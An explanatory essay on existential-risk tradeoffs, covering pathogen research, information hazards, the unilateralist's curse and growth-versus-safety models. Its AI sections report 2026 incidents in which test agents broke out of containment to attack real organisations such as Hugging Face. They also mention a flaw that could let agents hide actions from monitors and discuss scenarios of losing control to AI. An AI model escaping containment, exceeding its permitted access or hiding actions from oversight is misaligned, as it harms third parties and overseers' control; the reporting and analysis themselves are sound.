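Nuclear deflection of asteroids could also make war more likely, even if no one uses it to aim an asteroid at a target. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) compares the risk of war with the risk of an asteroid impact. If other methods can handle most asteroids, only the largest and most imminent would require nuclear explosives. The effect on conflict depends on how states would react, and Baum found this too uncertain to say whether nuclear deflection would reduce risk overall.

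### Research on dangerous pathogens

Biologists face the same dilemma far more often. In gain-of-function research, they alter pathogens in ways that may give them new abilities. Much of this work is harmless, but some of it could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. Supporters expect the research to show which animal viruses could cause a pandemic, so that health agencies can watch for them and vaccine makers can start work early. Critics worry that an altered pathogen could escape or that a published method could help an attacker.

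Protective research may already have caused one pandemic. A type of influenza that had vanished in 1957 came back in 1977 and spread around the world. It had hardly changed in those twenty years, as if it had been kept frozen, and many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Whether COVID-19 began in a laboratory is still in dispute.

Estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby calculated that each year of work on a dangerous, contagious influenza virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of starting one. Ron Fouchier, whose team in the Netherlands did such experiments, replied that the figure was less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

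Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident rates from high-security laboratories in general, while Fouchier accounted for his own laboratory's extra precautions. Cremer and Kemp warn that putting numbers on subjective judgements about risk can create a false sense of certainty, and this disagreement looks like a good example. The benefits of the research are no easier to measure, because nobody can identify a pandemic that it prevented.

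### American rules on pathogen research

The argument became public in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Bird flu researchers then voluntarily halted their work until early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals, but only a handful of projects reached the panel. In 2024 the White House extended special reviews to more studies (*Science*, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024).

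In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a replacement for those rules and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. By September the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy. Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, was still paying for risky work on viruses.

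The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a pathogen substantially more dangerous and could do serious harm to society. If a project only might do so, an independent body must review it first. Researchers judge their own proposals, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the ones they declare harmless. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

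The ban applies only to federally funded research. According to a footnote, stopping privately funded work will require new laws. Universities that receive federal money must report risky projects funded by others, but a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to supervise its own. Researchers may still design new organisms on a computer, as long as they don't build them or work with a country of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of agencies will instead monitor how AI is changing biology.

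Scientists disagree about whether the policy will make anyone safer. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has long campaigned for tighter controls, welcomes it and particularly likes its ban on creating mirror organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology, which supported strict oversight in principle in a 2026 statement, fears that the policy's broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, who favours strict controls, told reporters that the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

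Much depends on guidance that the agencies haven't published. The policy gives them 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier date and keeps all suspended projects on hold until NIH's own requirements are ready. Some of those projects may be harmless, and some may help against the next outbreak.

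A less prominent proposal, a draft replacement for NIH's biosafety guidelines, could improve the evidence on accidents. The current guidelines cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would cover all research with biohazards and require institutions to report every incident in the two highest-security classes of laboratory, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). The public can comment until October 19, 2026. Better records would narrow the disagreement about how often workers get infected, though they wouldn't settle how likely an infected worker is to start a pandemic.

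### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

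The FBI's case was circumstantial. Genetic markers linked the spores to a flask that Ivins looked after, and he had worked unusual hours in the laboratory shortly before the letters went out. Investigators thought he might have sent them to rescue his vaccine programme, which was in trouble. But over a hundred other people might have had access to material from the flask, and some of his colleagues never believed he did it. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but did not prove where the spores came from. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government eventually cleared and compensated.

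The spores belonged to a strain that laboratories used mainly to develop and test vaccines, so the anthrax probably came from protective research even if someone other than Ivins mailed it.

After the attack, the United States spent far more on biodefence, and many more people began working with dangerous pathogens. If the FBI was right about Ivins, this gave more people the kind of access he used. If ten times as many people have access, each must be, on average, a tenth as likely to misuse it for the total risk to stay the same. But the government also tightened its background checks, and the money paid for vaccines and stockpiles of medicine, so it's hard to say whether the expansion increased or reduced the overall danger of an attack.

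The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense believes the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. An insider who expects to escape blame has less reason not to carry out an attack.

### AI safety tests that reached real organisations

AI developers test whether their models can break into computer systems to learn which safeguards each model needs before release. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of one of these tests, and its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Hugging Face made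 the attack public on July 16, but OpenAI did not realise until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up wrongly, some as far back as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

Anthropic and OpenAI both cut back on risky work. Anthropic halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent got past its network restrictions, OpenAI announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, covering training and tests in which they use tools. Both companies have also promised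 to let outside evaluators work inside them.

A developer that stops these tests also stops learning what its models can do. Even the failed tests were useful, because they showed that the models would attack real targets if they could reach them. But Hugging Face never agreed to take part, and a developer that needs a real victim to learn this has failed to contain the danger it is testing.

### Information hazards

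An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom introduced the term in 2011. A recipe for a weapon can be hazardous, and so can the theory behind it. Nathan and Hyams give the physics of nuclear fission in the 1930s as an example. Sometimes drawing attention to a possibility is hazardous even if everyone could already have looked it up.

Warnings about biological weapons apparently drew the attention of al-Qaeda's leaders to them. In 2001 a journalist in Kabul bought a computer that the group had used and found a 1999 memo on it about chemical and biological weapons. According to the memo, the leaders had become aware of these weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. American officials had expressed such concern for years. In 1997, for example, the defence secretary held up a bag of sugar on television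 to illustrate the threat from anthrax.

Al-Qaeda then began a small biological weapons programme, which never produced a usable weapon. The memo is good evidence that warnings can give attackers ideas, but it doesn't show that these warnings did more harm than good, because they also led governments to prepare. Terrorists can also think of biological weapons without help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use them in the early 1990s, before most of the American warnings.

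Warnings can also frighten the public into demanding a dangerous remedy. Sagan and Ostro feared that a thorough asteroid survey would have this effect, because it would reveal more than 30,000 objects crossing Earth's orbit and thousands of near misses before it found one about to hit. Alarmed voters might then demand the deflection system that Sagan and Ostro wanted to postpone.

Secrecy about dangerous research can reveal what it is meant to hide, and it can keep information from people who could use it for protection. American physicists stopped publishing their work on fission during the Second World War. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from their journals, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. After the bird flu experiments of 2011, an American advisory board first wanted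 to withhold the methods but later supported publishing revised papers, partly because other countries might need the findings to watch for dangerous strains.

From October 13, 2026, companies that make DNA to order are expected under American standards to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not arrived. Detailed guidance would help the companies, but it could also help a customer trying to evade the screening. It could be shared with the companies privately, but it would be hard to keep secret because hundreds of employees would need to know it.

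The 2026 policy on pathogen research counts information hazards as a possible harm to society. Its safeguards can include telling a journal's publisher about the risks before submitting a paper. This is probably sensible, since withholding information is much easier to reverse than publishing it.

### Do warnings about AI make AI worse?

Language models learn from text that includes many stories and essays about AI turning against people. Some researchers worry that models learn to behave like the AI in those texts. If they do, warnings about AI would be an unusual kind of information hazard, because they would influence the AI itself.

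Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards. Some received extra artificial documents in which AI behaved badly, and others extra documents in which it behaved well. They then measured how often each model favoured harmful behaviour.

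The documents about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, while those about good behaviour reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank but did not disappear when the researchers trained the models further to act as assistants, as developers normally do.

The experiment supports the worry, but it gives little reason to stop writing about AI risk. The researchers deliberately added large amounts of text on one theme, whereas a single essay is a tiny fraction of a model's training data. Developers can also leave such texts out of the training data or, as the researchers did, add better examples. Both are easier than persuading thousands of authors not to write about the subject. A small model's test answers also may not predict what a much larger model would do with real power.

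### The unilateralist's curse

Keeping information secret is especially difficult when several people have it. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their discoveries about fission, because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the others then saw little point in withholding their own results.

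In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave the name "unilateralist's curse" to a problem that arises when each of several well-meaning actors can do something alone that affects everyone. Suppose an act is harmful, and each of five independent actors has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is 41%. With ten actors, it rises to 65%. The outcome depends on the actor who is most optimistic about the act, who is also the most likely to be mistaken.

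The curse is weaker if the actors make the same mistakes. Five scientists who all rely on one faulty study will probably be right or wrong together, so the chance that at least one of them acts may be little more than 10%.

The same arithmetic limits what a single country's ban can achieve. If one of the five actors is a government that stops funding an experiment, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls only from 41% to 34%.

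Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg discuss several remedies. The actors can share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can consider what the others' restraint implies. For example, an actor might start out thinking an act equally likely to be good or harmful, when each of five actors has an 80% chance of recognising a good act. If the actor's own evidence then suggests the act is good, they should be 89% confident that it is. But if they learn that the other four considered the act and declined, the chance that it is harmful is 98%.

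Actors can also agree to follow the group, for example by taking a vote. The table uses the same invented numbers.

| Who has to approve | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | almost 100% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

A majority vote prevents nearly all the harmful acts in this example and blocks only a few good ones. Requiring everyone's approval blocks many more good acts, because any one member can stop one by mistake. This reverse form of the curse also occurs with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

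Consultation can also have drawbacks. A scientist who asks twenty colleagues whether a discovery is too dangerous to publish has told twenty more people about it. A vote takes time, which may be short in an outbreak. The voters may also share an interest that biases them in the same direction, as virologists might when deciding on virus research or AI companies when deciding on AI.

The result of a vote also depends on who belongs to the group. Vladimir Pasechnik, the scientist who revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, acted alone and against the wishes of nearly everyone he worked with. If he had let his colleagues vote, he would have stayed silent, although most of the people the weapons endangered would presumably have wanted him to speak.

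## Slowing technology, and protection that does not last

Slowing new technology, the source of most existential risk, may well lower the hazard rate for a while, but it can also increase cumulative risk by prolonging a dangerous period. The chance of long-term survival depends on this cumulative risk, which is the area under the whole hazard curve.

### Getting through danger faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model that leaves out policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising. Each level has its own dangers and protections, such as the ability to engineer a virus and to make vaccines quickly. If the hazard rate at some level is 0.2% a year and humanity spends 100 years there, that adds 0.2 to cumulative risk, and the chance of surviving the period is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If humanity spends only 50 years there, the chance is 90%.

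Speed helps even when technology is becoming more dangerous. Suppose humanity faces an existential risk of 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.5% a year for another 50, and is safe after that. Cumulative risk is 0.3 and the chance of survival is 74%. If everything happens twice as fast, cumulative risk is 0.15 and the chance of survival is 86%. But people living through the faster version would probably think it was a mistake, because after 50 years they would have accumulated three times as much risk as people in the slower version. The slower version would reach the same total in year 70.

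The argument only works if the hazard rate eventually falls far enough to keep cumulative risk finite. Otherwise, a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Permanent stagnation is always fatal in this model, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

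A world that stopped developing technology at a hazard rate of 0.001% a year would eventually suffer a catastrophe, but it would last 100,000 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can shorten humanity's life expectancy if no path leads to lasting safety. Someone who cares mostly about the next few thousand years might reasonably choose to stop.

The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Anyone who thinks the risk is high today has to hope that the hypothesis is true, because otherwise humanity has no long future to protect, but this doesn't make the hypothesis more likely.

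### When slowing down helps

The result applies to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample of their own, in which the hazard rate is the product of two things:

hazard rate = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The first factor is technology, which grows faster when k is higher. The second is a safety factor, which shrinks over time regardless of technology, making the world safer. The area under this curve is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

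| Growth of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of long-term survival |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (none) | 1 | 37% |
| k = 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| k = 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| k = 1 or more | infinite | none |

Stopping technology altogether is the best of these options in this model, although it was fatal in the first. In the first model, all protection came from technology, so stopping technology also stopped protection from improving. In this one, protection improves independently of technology, so slowing technology gives protection time to catch up. For example, diplomats might build trust between rival states over decades, or researchers might work out how to control machines that nobody has built yet.

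Governments can also slow some technologies and not others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging techniques for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even several years of separation could be valuable if powerful AI is coming soon, since it might change everything else.

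### Why a richer world might be safer

The first model gives no reason to expect eventual safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives one by adding a government that can trade consumption for safety. With technology at level A, society could consume A, but it consumes only a share x of that and gives up the rest to reduce risk, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products.

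hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same. But if society keeps its consumption where it was, x halves, which divides the hazard rate by four. Together, the two changes halve the hazard rate without making society poorer.

Whether it would choose to do this depends on how quickly an additional dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Economists often assume that this value is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. With γ at 1.5, a fairly standard value, someone who becomes twice as rich values an additional dollar about a third as much as before. A richer life is also more worth preserving. So a society consumes everything and accepts growing danger while it is poor, then spends more and more on safety once it is rich.

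The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed a similar path as countries developed. Faster growth now helps in two more ways. It brings forward the years when people are rich enough to buy safety, and the prospect of a better future gives them more reason to be careful today. But long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough.

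In their simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden leap ten years ahead would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the graph easy to read, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

Risk also falls very slowly after the peak. Under their formula, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, taking about 170 years to halve. More than nine tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, so even if the curve has the right shape, a generation that saw risk start to fall would still have most of it ahead.

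There is some evidence that people buy more safety as they get richer. Works in Progress' *securing posterity*, which sets out an earlier version of the argument, points out that people will sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than they would have a hundred years ago. Clancy cites studies showing that health has taken a growing share of spending and research, and that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. However, most of this spending protects the people who pay for it, or at least their country. Protection from extinction is a public good, and these trends don't show that getting richer stops people from free-riding.

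The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but rejects it. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online summary of one of his papers, he objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this objection does not apply to their current model, in which technology itself is dangerous. But in that model, society can still reduce the danger by consuming less. That seems right for a hazardous industry, but it is doubtful that consuming less would offer the same protection against a recipe that a terrorist can download.

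### State risk and transition risk

Both of these models deal with state risk, the danger of staying in a certain condition. A freezer full of smallpox is a state risk because the virus might get out in any year it is kept. Transition risk is the danger of moving from one condition to another. Creating a new virus in a laboratory is a transition risk, and delaying the experiment by ten years does not in itself make it safer.

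The effect of speed on transition risk depends on whether several new technologies are more dangerous together than one after another. Suppose the yearly risk from new technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves how long it lasts. If ζ is 1, the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, perhaps because regulators can't keep up, the total doubles. If ζ is 0.5, perhaps because one safeguard covers several technologies at once, the total falls by about 30%.

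Both kinds of risk exist, and changing the speed of development can reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose that at today's speed a stage of development carries a state risk of 0.1 and a transition risk of 0.025, and that ζ is 2.

| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.2125 | 81% |
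| Today's | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 88% |
| Double | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Four times | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 88% |

The safest speed here is double today's. If the state risk were a sixteenth as large, the safest speed would be half today's, and a slowdown would reduce risk.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate which minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". A positive growth rate can still be lower than the present one. The result also concerns technology in general, and a two-year halt in one field is very different from permanent stagnation. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on this version of the paper, is therefore wrong to take the result as proof that slowing down is a mistake whenever danger already exists.

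Policy makes faster growth look better for transition risk too. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society has begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the values from their simulation, that limit is 5 instead of 1. This result relies on the assumption that one safety effort covers any number of simultaneous experiments. Testing sewage for new viruses fits that assumption, but protective equipment does not, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model exaggerates this effect.

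### How bad does policy have to be?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology reduces cumulative state risk only if a policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. Policy meets their quite low standard if society spends on safety until another dollar of safety is worth no more to it than another dollar of consumption, even if it discounts the future at an ordinary rate. A government can therefore meet the standard while caring very little about distant generations, but it fails if it neglects safety that would be worth buying for its own citizens. In the counterexample, the safety factor does not respond to technology at all, which would be a severe failure by this standard.

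Failures on this scale seem common. Countries free-ride on each other's efforts, and the United States appears to spend far less on preventing extinction than saving its own citizens' lives would justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this leaves out most of the relevant spending, such as the output countries give up by regulating dangerous industries. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that policy is far from optimal even at an ordinary discount rate.

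It is harder to say whether the failures will last. If governments start taking the risks seriously after a first serious disaster, faster growth might still be safer overall. But some technologies may not leave them time to respond. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. They find that a planner who couldn't reduce the risk of extinction from such AI to zero might prefer not to develop it. They also expect competition to push companies into handing more decisions to AI, and think that an AI takeover would be irreversible. People might then lose control before they became rich enough to make themselves safe.

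A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the case for speed fails if risk is low now and the coming peak is very high. By itself, a higher peak gives people more reason to get past it quickly, but a delay is useful if they can lower the peak before they reach it. The commenter thought that most people worried about existential risk were trying to do this by spending more on safety while growth continued. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this in their caveats and say explicitly that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

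### What faster science might cost

Clancy worked for Open Philanthropy and wanted to know whether it should fund efforts to speed up science. His model compares the benefits of faster science for income and health with the danger that it would let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. Leaving such dangers out, he estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

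His model uses the idea of a time of perils differently. The perils begin when engineering a dangerous virus becomes much easier, and faster science brings that date forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on the possibility that science will later end the perils, which he treats as a separate question. In one of his examples, a philanthropist speeds up academic biology while companies develop AI on their own schedule. If the AI would have produced a defence against engineered viruses, the philanthropist has given terrorists the viruses before the defence is ready. As in the earlier, less realistic counterexample, the protection arrives at the same time however fast biology moves.

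Clancy finds that if extinction is impossible, science remains worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of the world's population every year, which is about 12 million people today. To see whether the danger might be that large, he uses a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions, and the rest were experts on the risks. The table gives their median estimates of the chance that a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The last two columns give the yearly chances these estimates imply.

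| Pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year, 2030–2050 | Per year, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% | 0.20% | 0.07% |

The experts' figures seem to show a time of perils that ends around 2050, which would favour getting through it quickly. But their figures for natural pandemics also fall. The experts may expect better medicine to deal with both, or they may not have adjusted their answers enough for the longer period, which is a common mistake.

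Both groups expect yearly deaths to be well below the 0.15% limit, so the decision depends on the risk of extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. If the experts are right, in one version of the model it is better not to speed up science once the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If the superforecasters are right, the same conclusion holds only if the future is enormously valuable. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but their track record is on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

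### What a pause in AI development could achieve

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to a pause in AI development. It models a company's progress from the point where its AI fully automates software engineering to the point where its AI beats the best human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says they are not estimates.

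A pause removes transition risk while it lasts. State risk continues, because the company keeps using the AI it already has. What the company gains is time for safety research, which makes every later system less dangerous. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so that 35.6% is left after a year. Without a pause, the cumulative risk is 1.386. With a year's pause at the start, it is:

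0.018 (while waiting) + 0.356 × 1.386 = 0.511

This gives a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The calculation can't show that a pause would work, because Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. It is more useful for seeing how much the result depends on that number. If research were half as productive, the chance would be 57%. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the chance slightly, to about 76%.

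The timing of a pause also matters. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, as AI speeds up its own development. State risk is tiny at the start, so pausing then adds almost no risk. Just before the end it is about 0.6 a month, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe in a single month. A company that waited until then to pause would also have to switch off its best AI.

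Available computing power also keeps growing during a pause. In the scenario it quadruples every year, so a company that does only safety research for a year can then develop its AI along the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it puts all the rest into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even when research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Customers would get no service until month 30, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

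Gan doesn't model how rivals behave, but limits the delay to 12 months, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up with a leader that stopped. Gan also considers limiting the hazard to about 5% per month, which would require safety research to make the final system 57 times less dangerous. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can satisfy both limits. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

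### The training pauses of 2026

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months. During the first, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI reported in its September post *Path to Astra* that it restarted its largest planned training run on August 28.

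According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI said when the second pause began that it would not resume training until it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also said it expected to need more pauses as new problems appeared. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

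OpenAI used the second pause mostly to test and repair its containment. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and tightened its network restrictions. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so people outside the company benefited too (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

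On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

These pauses were much smaller than the one in Gan's model. If OpenAI were at the start of that scenario, 11 days of ordinary safety research would remove about 3% of later hazard and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 74%. OpenAI also spent the time repairing its network, which protects people until a more capable agent finds another way out, whereas Gan assumes that safety knowledge keeps working on every later system. But OpenAI stopped both training its most advanced models and using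 them internally, so it also reduced the state risk from those models.

It is hard to know what the pauses changed. OpenAI could have looked for the same flaws while training continued, but it would probably have fixed them more slowly, and the models would have run behind the faulty defences in the meantime. That seems a good enough reason to pause, even if the effect on long-term risk was tiny.

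Rivals kept releasing new systems. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and 9to5Google reported Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Both companies must have trained these systems before OpenAI stopped, so the releases don't show that anyone took advantage of the pause. Eleven days is also much shorter than the year that the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up. A pause of many months would test the race models better.

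Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, then paused for several weeks that summer. That pause has probably ended too, though it is less clear whether the company has restarted its outside hacking tests.

### What one safer century is worth

Suppose a pause or a treaty does make the present century safer. How much this adds to the long-term future depends on the centuries that follow. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows this with a simple model. Each century that humanity completes has the same value v, each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then:

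v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if existential risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose an intervention removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no later effect. The chance of surviving the century goes up by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. Multiplying the two gives the gain:

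fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is high, halving it is more likely to save the world, but the world isn't expected to last as long afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century of human life.

The result is a problem for people who argue that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is therefore overwhelmingly important. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, fighting poverty. The work can still be worthwhile, because a tenth of the value of a century in which billions of people live is an enormous amount of good by ordinary standards. Four centuries is also longer than the 100 years at which, on the experts' forecasts, faster science can come out as harmful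 overall in Clancy's model.

More durable protection helps less than one might expect. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth N times v. If the risk starts at 20%, removing a tenth of it in every future century is worth only five ninths of v, because humanity would still face an 18% risk each century and would not last much longer. Thorstad also considers a case where the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century, but 50v when it is 0.2%.

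A time of perils changes the result greatly. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for a while and then drops permanently to a low level. Thorstad's formula gives the following values for an intervention that removes a tenth of this century's risk.

| Length of the time of perils | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
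| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

An intervention that lasts only a few decades can have an enormous effect, but only if the time of perils is short and the risk afterwards is very low. It would then help humanity reach a safe period that the intervention did nothing to create. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation gives the hypothesis only limited support, since the simulated hazard rate takes well over a century to halve after its peak.

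### Events that cancel the difference

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023) asks how long an intervention goes on making a difference when it aims to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. In his main example, that state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation. Preventing an extinction this century leaves the world in that state, but later events can make the intervention irrelevant.

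Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. Negative events destroy the gain, as when a later war kills everyone, while positive ones make it unnecessary, as when another intelligent species would have evolved and built a civilisation in any case. After either kind, the world is the same as it would have been without the intervention, so the intervention stops adding value.

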